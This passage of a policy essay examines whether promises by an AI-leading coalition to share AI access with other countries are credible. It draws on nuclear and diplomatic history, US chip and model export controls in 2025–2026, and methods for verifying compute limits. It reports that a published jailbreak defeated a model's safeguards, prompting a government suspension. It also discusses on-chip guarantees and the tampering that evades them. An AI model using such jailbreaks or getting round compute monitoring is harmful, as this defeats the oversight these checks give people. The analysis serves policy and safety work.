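A partner also has to consider how long the leader will need what it supplies. AI could soon replace many programmers and call-center workers. Minerals, electricity and sites for data centers will probably take longer to replace, because that requires opening mines or building power stations. Advanced chipmaking may fall somewhere in between. The United States is already paying companies to make more chips at home, partly to depend less on Taiwan.

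Fear of retaliation, as well as trade, can lead rivals to keep their promises. Forethought describes an agreement in which two powers grow in proportion, so that neither can ever overwhelm the other, and each retaliates against small violations. This works only if each side can see the other's strength, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty followed a similar logic by limiting missile defenses, which left both superpowers vulnerable to retaliation. But a power might build the decisive AI system in secret, which inspectors would find much harder to detect than a missile field.

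### A share of control

A leader can also give its partners a say over the technology itself. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to give away some of its new strength, so that others have less reason to attack it. Similarly, in classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its neighbors gain some too. An AI leader could share control through a joint project, a veto over important decisions, or the gradual merging of functions that each country now performs alone. Forethought cites the European Union as a precedent for merging, since its founders deliberately made their countries more dependent on one another.

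The Quebec Agreement, Aschenbrenner's model for an AI alliance, is a less encouraging precedent. The 1943 pact gave the United States and Britain a veto over each other's use of the atomic bomb. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. Most members of Congress knew nothing of these secret agreements, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Britain gave up its veto in 1948. It built its own bomb by 1952 and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The United States resumed close nuclear cooperation with Britain the next year.

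The United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets with Britain when it no longer needed British scientists, and resumed when Britain had something to offer again. Its other reasons included a fear of spies and, in 1958, alarm at Soviet progress. Still, a partner in an AI project would be unwise to rely on a president's secret promise, or on a veto over computers that are all in the United States. The partner would be safer if some of the essential computers and staff were in its own country, so that the project could not easily continue without it.

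### AI systems that carry out commitments

AI might eventually let states make promises they cannot make today. Forethought suggests that a government could build AI systems with the authority to carry out an agreement even against that government's interests. Two powers could also jointly build a third force, run by AI and strong enough to punish either of them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests a less drastic option, a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country disempower others. If the refusal were reliable, it would remove the main reason to fear that a leader will change their mind.

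The recipient would have to know that the leader was using the system the recipient had inspected, could not retrain it later, and had no other system without the same commitment. An AI that retaliates automatically might respond to a false alarm, and an AI that can make promises binding can also make threats binding.

Even an honest leader might fail to build the AI it intended. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes human honor partly to the advantages of keeping promises among people who deal with each other repeatedly. It argues that an AI could do its work without such a sense of honor. The argument concerns promises that AIs make themselves, but an AI that enforces a treaty would also need training that made it similarly reliable. Forethought is unsure whether a sharing deal between great powers is possible, though it is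 more hopeful than not. For an offer made in the next few years, AI enforcement is too untested to replace the ordinary ways of making a promise credible.

### Ukraine and Libya

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia. In return it received fuel for its nuclear power stations, American money for dismantling missiles, and the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. In the memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the United Nations Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons.

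Ukraine sent the last nuclear warheads to Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain had promised no military help, though they later gave a great deal. Russia could veto any action by the Security Council. Ukraine kept what it received early, but the promise that depended on Russia's restraint twenty years later failed. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the weapons because nobody would give it a meaningful guarantee.

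The analogy has limits. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine would have had to take control of the weapons and maintain them at great expense, probably under sanctions. A country that gives up a working AI program may be giving up more than Ukraine did. Belarus and Kazakhstan received similar assurances on the same day, and Russia has invaded neither. The text of the agreement was also weak from the start. When Belarus complained in 2013 that American sanctions amounted to economic coercion, the American embassy replied that the memorandum was not legally binding.

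Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced in December 2003 that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs. The United States and Britain offered better relations, and for several years they followed through. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In 2011, when Gaddafi used his army against an uprising, a NATO-led coalition bombed his forces. Rebels killed him that October. North Korea's government said at the time that the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya easier to attack.

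The American and British governments had made no public promise to protect Gaddafi from a revolt, and the Security Council had authorized force to protect civilians. Libya was also far from having a bomb, so it is hard to know whether keeping the program would have saved him. Still, the case shows that a coalition could share every benefit it had promised an autocratic government and also help that government's opponents overthrow it. Amodei's hope that AI will help dissidents everywhere gives such a government a reason to ask for a written promise of noninterference.

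### The 0.7 percent target

Promises to share money have a longer record. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly called on rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income in aid by the middle of the decade. According to the OECD, its main donor members gave 0.33 percent in 2024, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met the target. The OECD then projected that aid would fall a further 9 to 17 percent in 2025, the year the United States closed its aid agency.

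The United States, which would lead most of the proposed AI coalitions, broke no promise because it never accepted the target. It gave about 0.22 percent in 2024. But the countries that did accept the target have mostly missed it for half a century without any penalty. A recipient should not count on a general commitment to share AI's profits unless a donor faces consequences for paying less than it promised.

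### Whether abundance would make sharing easy

Optimists reply that all this assumes sharing will be expensive. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the early nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler argued that if AI expands the world's resources enormously, groups with very different aims can all get most of what they want. They would then gain more by ensuring the expansion is safe than by fighting over their shares. "Paretotopian" comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, as does "Pareto improvement," a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

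In an example from Forethought, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and whichever wins the race will control 10,000 while the other falls to 1. Each values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. A country with an even chance of winning would therefore value the race the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each side 5,000. Both should prefer the split unless one of them has more than about a 92 percent chance of winning.

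Even after the race, the winner could give away 1 percent, or 100 units, and make the loser ten times richer than it is today. On the same scale, the gift would lower the winner's welfare by only about a tenth of 1 percent. In the repeated exchange, this makes c tiny. If c fell from 4 to 0.04, the leader would keep its promise even if the recipient's cooperation were worth only 0.05.

The history of aid gives this argument mixed support. Since 2003, the United States has paid for HIV treatment for millions of people in poor countries and received little in return except goodwill, so governments are sometimes generous when it costs them little. But rich countries gave about a third of 1 percent of their income in aid in 1970 and about the same share in 2024, although they had become far richer. If that share held while AI multiplied their incomes a hundredfold, poor countries would still receive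 a hundred times as much aid. They could not be sure of getting it, though, since governments can cut aid for reasons that have little to do with what they can afford.

Growth reduces the loss from sharing power much less than the loss from sharing money, since only one side can have military superiority however rich both become. Suppose that the leader loses 3 units in money and 1 in influence by sharing with Talvera. If growth cuts the loss in money to 0.03, the total falls from 4 to 1.03, and the leader needs much less from Talvera in return. If the leader instead loses 3 units in money and 5 in power by sharing with a rival, the same growth cuts the total only from 8 to 5.03, so the leader would still break its promise if v had fallen to 4.

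A rival could also turn its share into weapons. If the American economy grew a hundredfold from about $30 trillion a year and the United States gave China 1 percent of the result, China would receive $30 trillion a year, roughly thirty times the current American military budget. The United States would still be much richer, but a country with enough weapons can devastate an enemy that is ahead of it.

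Drexler's argument therefore makes promises of medicine and money to countries like Talvera more believable, provided the leader does not see those countries as threats. It does less to reassure China, which would also want to know that the winner could not dictate to it. The two sides can best bargain over that while both still think they might lose, because in Forethought's example, a country that is sure of winning has no selfish reason to accept less than everything.

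## How American terms of access changed in 2025 and 2026

A recipient can also judge an American promise by how the United States has handled access so far. The terms on which foreigners can get American chips and models have changed repeatedly since January 2025, sometimes becoming stricter and sometimes looser.

| When | Change and legal instrument | Who it affected | Notice | How long it lasted |
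|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation that rationed chips by country | Nearly every country | Four months before most of it applied | Four months, with no enforcement |
| May 2025 | Political agreements on chips for the Gulf | The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar | Not needed | Permits followed over 18 months |
| July 2025 | Executive order creating the AI Exports Program | Foreign buyers of American AI | Not needed | Still running |
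| April 2026 | Anthropic's own decision to limit Claude Mythos Preview | Everyone it did not choose | None | About two months, until a similar model went on sale |
| June 12, 2026 | Commerce Department letter on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign nationals by law, all users in practice | None for users | 18 days |
| July 2026 | Regulation easing chip exports to the UAE | Its government and approved companies | Not needed | Apparently still in force |
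| November 19, 2026 | Regulation requiring chip licenses for five more countries | Buyers there without an American parent company | Three days | Still in force in early December |
| November 23, 2026 | Chip deal with Qatar | Qatar's AI company and American operators | Not needed | Due to run through 2028 |

### The Diffusion Rule

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy advanced chips with few limits, while countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, could buy almost none. Each of the remaining countries, well over 100 of them, would get an allowance of about 50,000 chips of the kind Nvidia was then selling, to last through 2027. A government could roughly double its allowance by signing an agreement with Washington on export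 controls and security, so the rule included a conditional offer. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, which excluded Poland and Portugal.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, amid what Morrison Foerster calls protests from industry and American partners and allies. The administration said it would write a replacement but did not settle what it would be. The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it.

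Most countries gained from the withdrawal, because it removed a limit on what they could buy. The top-tier allies lost a privilege that had never applied in practice. But anyone deciding whether to finance a data center abroad then had to work with a rule that had not been formally repealed and that nobody enforced. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear in those months which parts of the rule still applied.

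### Chips for the Gulf

Trump toured the Gulf in the week he dropped the rule, and announced agreements with individual governments instead. The UAE agreement reportedly allowed the country up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, the leading Emirati AI company, and most of the rest to data centers run by American companies.

The United States issued the permits slowly. Microsoft said it received licenses for the UAE in September 2025. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That was about a third of G42's reported annual share. A license only sets a maximum, and there seems to be no public count of how many chips have arrived.

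In July 2026 the UAE got much better terms when a new regulation let the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, obtain AI chips without a license (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The Commerce Department's stated reasons included the country's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began that February, as well as trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

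Some of the conditions concerned ownership. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports that G42 must become American within nine months. The regulation also provides for favorable review of chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency linked to Trump's family for a $2 billion investment and that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States had received in return.

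The UAE's experience counts against the view that Washington only takes access away. But it is weak evidence that access will last, because the reasons for the better terms could disappear. A country that gets license-free chips for helping in a war could lose them after a quarrel, and the Commerce Department could make that change with another regulation.

Qatar waited longer for its chip deal, which came 18 months after it signed an economic partnership with Trump in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce values that partnership at $1.2 trillion or more. The chip deal allows QAI, the national company, to buy up to 100,000 chips, twice the basic allowance that the Diffusion Rule would have given the whole country. The announcement mentions no minimum, no delivery schedule, and no penalty if the United States does not grant the licenses.

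### Sixteen months to draw up a menu

The AI Exports Program is the Trump administration's main offer to countries without a deal of their own. Trump ordered it on July 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14320, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set it up. Commerce announced the launch on the day of the deadline, according to Abrams, of the law firm Steptoe. Under the plan, groups of American companies would assemble complete packages, from chips and data to models, security and applications, and the government would help sell them abroad.

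In March 2026, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described a rollout that was late and sometimes confused. Companies could apply from April through June, and the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) counted 78 applications. Commerce named the first 33 packages on November 16, nearly 16 months after Trump's order. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of them, a bundle of cloud software and AI agents from Salesforce. American diplomats will now offer foreign governments what the program calls a "menu" of these packages.

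By late November the program had chosen its sellers but had apparently not completed an export. American companies were selling AI abroad without the program the whole time. A second phase opened on November 30 for companies that want help with a single deal and do not offer a complete package.

The program would give buyers little assurance even if it were faster. According to Mondaq's summary of the call for proposals, selected packages "may receive" quicker export-control reviews, priority in government-to-government talks and referrals for federal financing. The quicker review is therefore not guaranteed, and it can still end in a refusal. The program also makes its commitments to American companies, so a foreign government that buys a package has a contract with the seller but no promise from the US government that the service will continue.

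### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic, rather than the government, limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking to put on general sale. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar.

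The launch partners Anthropic named were American, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organizations that maintain important software, but it did not name most of them at the time, so it is hard to tell how many were foreign. Outsiders still benefited in part, because fixes to widely used software protect users in every country. But a foreign bank with flaws in its own private systems had to wait for access, and it could appeal only to Anthropic.

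At least one foreign government had early access to the next models. Before the June launch, Anthropic worked with the UK AI Security Institute, among others, to find weaknesses in the new safeguards by attacking them. A country with skilled testers may therefore get access earlier than one that only asks for it, though access for testing does not give a health ministry a service it can use.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

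On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public model built on the more capable Mythos 5, with safeguards against uses such as hacking. The next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, a well-known figure published what they claimed was a jailbreak, a way to defeat those safeguards. American officials then reportedly pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. According to an account reproduced in The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, Amodei asked for more time and information, and Treasury Secretary Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

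Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export control directive, received on June 12, 2026, that barred every foreign national from both models. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Sorting customers by nationality on a shared cloud service was impractical, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

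For years American export controls had covered chips and the tools for making them. Stanciuc reports that several accounts call the June order the first export control aimed at specific AI models. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of some advanced models, but the government had abandoned it a year earlier. The June order shows that Washington can control specific models with a letter to one company and does not need a general rule.

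According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling every model with one this narrow would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

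The administration blamed Anthropic for the order. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said that the company had been unwilling to address the concerns and had lost the government's trust. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a supply-chain blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). That dispute may have had nothing to do with the order, but a foreign customer of an American AI company still depends on the company's relations with the US government, which the customer cannot influence.

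A small group of American cybersecurity firms got access back first. The government let them use Mythos 5 in the last week of June, according to the German broadcaster DW. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Wider access began returning on July 1.

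In exchange, Anthropic committed to proactively detecting and addressing security risks, helping to develop standards for future models, and reporting malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The reporting commitment matters to foreign customers because an American company may now tell American officials what they do with the model. Bove (2026) adds that Lutnick described the talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

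None of the reported commitments gives allied governments warning of a future suspension, a chance to comment on it or a way to appeal. The order had made no exception for allies either, so British officials who had helped test Fable's safeguards were treated the same as other foreign nationals.

### Two ways to read the June suspension

On one reading, the suspension shows that access to a model on someone else's servers can end in an evening, whatever the customer was promised. A more reassuring reading is that the US government had a security concern about a new model, the company addressed it, and access returned within three weeks. The order concerned one company's models, and the government does not seem to have used it to extract anything from other countries.

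The interruption lasted 19 days, so recipients did not lose access permanently. But how reassuring that is depends on why the order was reversed. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so the order also cut off American businesses, which gave American politicians a reason to want it resolved. If the company had been able to check nationality, Americans would have kept the models, and foreign users would have had to rely on their own governments' influence in Washington.

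If Anthropic receives a similar order again, it may be able to cut off foreign users without cutting off Americans. Dean Ball, a former White House official, said after the order that people should expect to have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Better controls would let a company keep serving Americans, which would make a long suspension of foreign access less harmful to the United States.

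A suspension could also do more harm than the June one did, because Fable 5 was only three days old. No hospital had reorganized its work around it, and customers could go back to the older Anthropic model they had been using that Monday. In Talvera's illustrative figures, losing access after years of dependence would leave it 18 units a year worse off than keeping it, or $3.6 billion at $200 million a unit. If that loss were spread evenly over the year, a 19-day suspension would cost Talvera about $190 million, nearly a quarter of what it gains from the deal in a year. A backup would cut the loss to about $125 million.

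A recipient should therefore expect suspensions without warning and should not assume that they will all be short. The case shows that the American government can legally stop foreign access to a model within hours and was willing to do so without exempting its allies, but one case cannot show how often this will happen.

### New restrictions in November

Later in the summer, the United States moved toward more trade. Besides easing chip exports to the UAE, it started a State Department program in August to speed up trade in AI-related goods with its allies under Pax Silica (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). On November 16, the Commerce Department named the 33 packages it wanted to sell to the world, but it also released the rule requiring chip licenses for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. BIS, the bureau that issued the rule, did not initiate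 it and attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

The rule took effect three days later. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule came into force. Under the rule's text, the 90 days that Johnson mentions apply only to data centers that already supply large amounts of compute to companies from China or other embargoed countries. Some shipments already in transit qualify for a separate 30-day grace period. A buyer in Malaysia whose chips had not yet left the factory had little time to prepare.

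Cooperating with Washington did not keep Indonesia or Malaysia off the list. The rule followed reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had passed billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, which Megaspeed denies. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials had raided the company's local subsidiary earlier in the year as part of an inquiry that the FBI requested, and that Malaysia was checking whether chips had been re-exported. Singapore responded that it was a trusted place to do business under the rule of law, and began talks with American officials about the details. Thailand promised to examine its data centers more closely.

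The rule also changes the conditions on chips that customers already own. If a data center anywhere in the world begins supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, its owner now needs an American license, even if the chips arrived years ago. Data centers that were already doing so must get a license by mid-February or face restrictions on future purchases. The United States can therefore change the terms of use after chips are sold, at least for owners who want to buy more.

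The new license requirement for the five countries does not apply to companies headquartered in the United States, provided that exporters report the sales. Two data centers on the same street in Kuala Lumpur can therefore face different rules if only one has an American parent company. Other decisions of the period also favored American companies, including the requirement that G42 become American, the allocation of two-thirds of Qatar's chips to American operators, and the early return of Mythos 5 to American firms. A recipient that relies on an American-run data center may get its chips sooner and with less paperwork, but it gives up control over them.

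### Whether anyone held a binding promise

None of the governments that lost access in these two years seems to have held a binding promise that access would continue. The Diffusion Rule was a regulation addressed to exporters, and the United States decided which countries were in even its top tier. Malaysia and Singapore had been buying chips under rules that Washington could change on its own. Fable's foreign users had contracts with Anthropic, not with the United States. The Gulf states come closest to an exception, but they received political agreements, and their permits have grown since.

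The United States does not seem to have made a treaty on AI access, so its record shows only how it treats countries without one. Recipients can take some comfort that their terms sometimes improved, but the absence of broken treaties is not evidence that the United States would keep a treaty, and nothing in the record shows that it would break one.

No commitment from this period has yet had to survive a change of president. The Diffusion Rule is the only one of these policies that has gone through one, and the new administration dropped it within four months. Qatar's deal runs through 2028, so it is due to end about three weeks before the next president takes office.

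## Checking compliance and enforcing the bargain

A recipient can count the chips it receives, but it is harder for the coalition to check how the recipient uses them. Governments have faced the same difficulty since the 1950s with nuclear technology, which can produce both electricity and bombs.

### The nuclear bargain

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to a new international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. The shared stockpile stayed small. Instead, under the program that became known as Atoms for Peace, the United States made separate agreements with dozens of countries and supplied research reactors, fuel and training. Recipients promised to use the help only for peaceful purposes and to accept inspections, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gradually took over after it opened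 in 1957.

These inspections, known as safeguards, work like an audit. A government declares its nuclear material, inspectors check the declaration against what they find, and cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). If a state breaks the rules, the agency's board can suspend aid, ask the state to return what it received, and report the state to the UN Security Council. Since 1978, American law has required new nuclear cooperation agreements to let the United States demand its material and equipment back if the recipient tests a bomb.

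An audit covers only what a government declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program while inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. The IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared facilities.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty turned this exchange into a general rule in 1970. Under Article II, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article III requires these countries to accept safeguards and forbids other members to supply them with nuclear material outside safeguards. In return, Article IV recognizes their right to civilian nuclear energy and commits members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament. Inspectors can check much of what Articles II and III require, but Articles IV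 and VI set no quantities or dates, so it is very hard to prove that a supplier has shared too little or negotiated too slowly.

India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water, and India had promised both countries to use their help peacefully. India said it had kept its word because the explosion was peaceful, and this claim had some basis, since Article V of the treaty provides for peaceful explosions. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but the reactor kept running until 2010. India could defend the test by its stated purpose, which is a reason for an AI agreement to ban a measurable act, such as a training run above a certain size, instead of a purpose.

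The main supplier countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 they published common export rules that called for restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. In 1992 they agreed to sell reactors and fuel to countries other than the recognized nuclear powers only if those countries put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. Many developing countries complained that a club of sellers was narrowing a right that Article IV calls inalienable. In 2008 the group exempted India from the 1992 rule, so a country that had refused the treaty and built a bomb got much of the trade that others had earned through restraint. The complaint under Article VI is that the five recognized nuclear powers still have their weapons, although the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

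Civilian nuclear aid may also have helped spread nuclear weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested this by comparing countries year by year, using data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries started weapons programs only 15 times in his data, in about 0.2 percent of the observations. In a simple comparison, countries with at least one agreement were about 500 percent more likely to start a program. The link held in regressions that accounted for other causes, such as industrial capacity and conflicts with neighbors, and it was stronger for countries involved in military disputes.

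One objection is that governments that already want a bomb may seek civilian aid for that reason. Fuhrmann tried to correct for this by modeling both decisions together, but with 15 cases the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Matthew Kroenig argued that the danger comes mainly from sensitive help, such as enrichment plants, rather than ordinary reactors. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programs were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. He argued that such programs attract scrutiny and make sanctions more damaging.

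If Kroenig is right, a coalition should worry less about sharing medical AI than about sharing training methods, model weights and large stocks of chips. Miller's argument suggests that a country whose hospitals rely on the coalition's models has more to lose by cheating.

### What the coalition has to check

Talvera has promised not to train a frontier model and to keep out data-center customers with Chinese owners. The coalition needs to check that Talvera keeps both promises and that the 5,000 chips its national company may buy stay where they should be. In this table, the ratings for finding hidden data centers follow Scher and colleagues, who measure computing power in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The other ratings are rougher judgments.

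| What to check | Main methods | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden data centers of 100,000 chips | Satellite images, electricity use | High |
| Hidden data centers of 10,000 chips | The same, plus other intelligence | Fairly high |
| Hidden data centers of 1,000 chips | Sales records, informants, inspections | Uncertain |
| Hidden groups of under 100 chips | The same | Low |
| Location of registered chips | Serial numbers, random inspections, timed signals | High if the owner cooperates |
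| Large training runs in known data centers | Provider's records, power and network measurements, rerunning declared work | High if the coalition runs the site, otherwise medium |
| Real identity of customers | Ownership records, payment data | Medium, since shell companies can hide owners |
| Leaked model weights | Security audits, informants | Low |

How much a hidden data center matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations it requires. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100 chips running efficiently would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than developers used for some well-known open-weight models. A thousand would take 12 days, but they would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which the Biden administration required developers to report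 training runs. A coalition can therefore tolerate a few hidden chips if it only wants to prevent frontier training, but not if it wants to stop much smaller runs.

Talvera would need nearly eight months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it used all 5,000 chips for nothing else. Inspectors would have plenty of time to notice, unless the chips were much faster than H100s.

Random inspections work well on registered chips. If Talvera's company has secretly sold 100 of its 5,000 chips, inspectors who check 100 at random have about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors can also check a chip's location remotely. The chip responds to a signal from a trusted server, and because nothing travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away it can be. This shows that the chip is still in Talvera, but not who is using it.

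Protecting a model's weights is much harder than enforcing limits on training. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that evading training limits would require tampering with many chips, while stealing a powerful model might require tampering with only one.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) ranks customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible way to verify compliance, followed by remote sensing, inspections, and mechanisms built into chips. All of these need staff, and the Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reports that the head of the American export-control agency considers its enforcement side understaffed. The allegations against Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company, involve billions of dollars'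 worth of chips and, if true, mean that existing checks missed a very large leak.

### Guarantees built into chips

Aarne and Petrie propose adding a small security processor to each AI chip, inside a casing that would disable the device if anyone tampered with it. The processor could produce signed records of what the chip had done, such as how long a training run lasted, without revealing the data. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking training runs above a certain size until a model passed a safety test.

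Rival governments would have to trust the device. One suggestion is to give each chip two security processors, one from each side, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. Another is to take apart one finished device in every thousand. If someone had sabotaged 1,000 devices, this would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one.

These devices are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the ideal version would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might be possible within months. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress. Older chips would still lack the device, so the coalition would also need a registry and inspections. A government could also claim to have lost chips that it was secretly using, which Aarne and Petrie call the missing chips problem. They propose that each chip require a regularly renewed license, which the coalition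 could refuse to renew for chips that had disappeared.

They also model whether such an agreement would hold between two roughly equal powers. Set the value of the agreement to each side at 1 and the value of winning an AI race at w. A race ends in catastrophe with probability q, and if it does not, the side that cheated first wins with probability f. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. Neither side gains by cheating if

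wf(1 − q) < 1

With w = 1.5 and q = 0.1, cheating pays only if f is above 0.74. Other values give these thresholds:

| Value of winning | Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Cheating pays if the cheater's chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 34% | It never pays |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |

Inspections help keep f close to one half, because a side that catches the other cheating within days can resume racing almost as soon as the cheater did. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies compliance may be more stable than one that builds the rules into every chip. If one side found a way to disable the built-in rules, the other would lose time because its own chips would still be bound by them.

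The model fits two nearly equal rivals better than it fits most benefit-sharing offers, which come from the country that is ahead. A country with an 80 percent chance of winning an open race is above the 0.74 threshold. With the same values, it expects 1.08 from racing and 1 from the agreement, so it would break the agreement even if inspections exposed the violation at once. It would comply only if the agreement were worth more to it or its lead were smaller.

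### The Emirati assurance framework

In February 2026 the Emirati company G42 announced that it intended to build an assurance framework for its American chips. The framework would verify where the chips are and who controls them, and continuously monitor their location and authorized use. Cryptographic tracking would record how much the chips are used, down to the tokens (pieces of text) that models process.

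The chips would run inside what G42 calls a Regulated Technology Environment, with restricted access, screened staff and constant logging. The State Department said this environment was already operating and the common operating picture was still being explored, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also tied continued chip access to "demonstrable security compliance". At least part of the framework may therefore still have been a plan when the United States exempted G42 from chip licenses in July.

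G42 has a strong interest in preventing leaks, because a leak would cause it to lose access to chips. But a company that reports on itself has an interest in hiding small leaks, so Washington needs an outside party to check. American officials sometimes approve private firms for this. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) discloses that the consultancy's security team has this role for a Saudi supercomputer, and that the team helped design the environment for G42's chips while at another firm. An expert who has built such a system knows where to look for weaknesses, but should not certify that same system.

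The July exemption also has a strict enforcement clause. According to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, the exemption expires automatically after 270 days, in April 2027, unless the American agency gives notice. Under such a clause, the coalition can end access by doing nothing and does not have to prove a breach. A recipient could instead ask for access to continue unless the coalition shows that something is wrong.

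### Enforcement in two draft treaties

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would stop progress toward superintelligence worldwide. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that would let frontier development continue unless a model posed an unacceptable risk.

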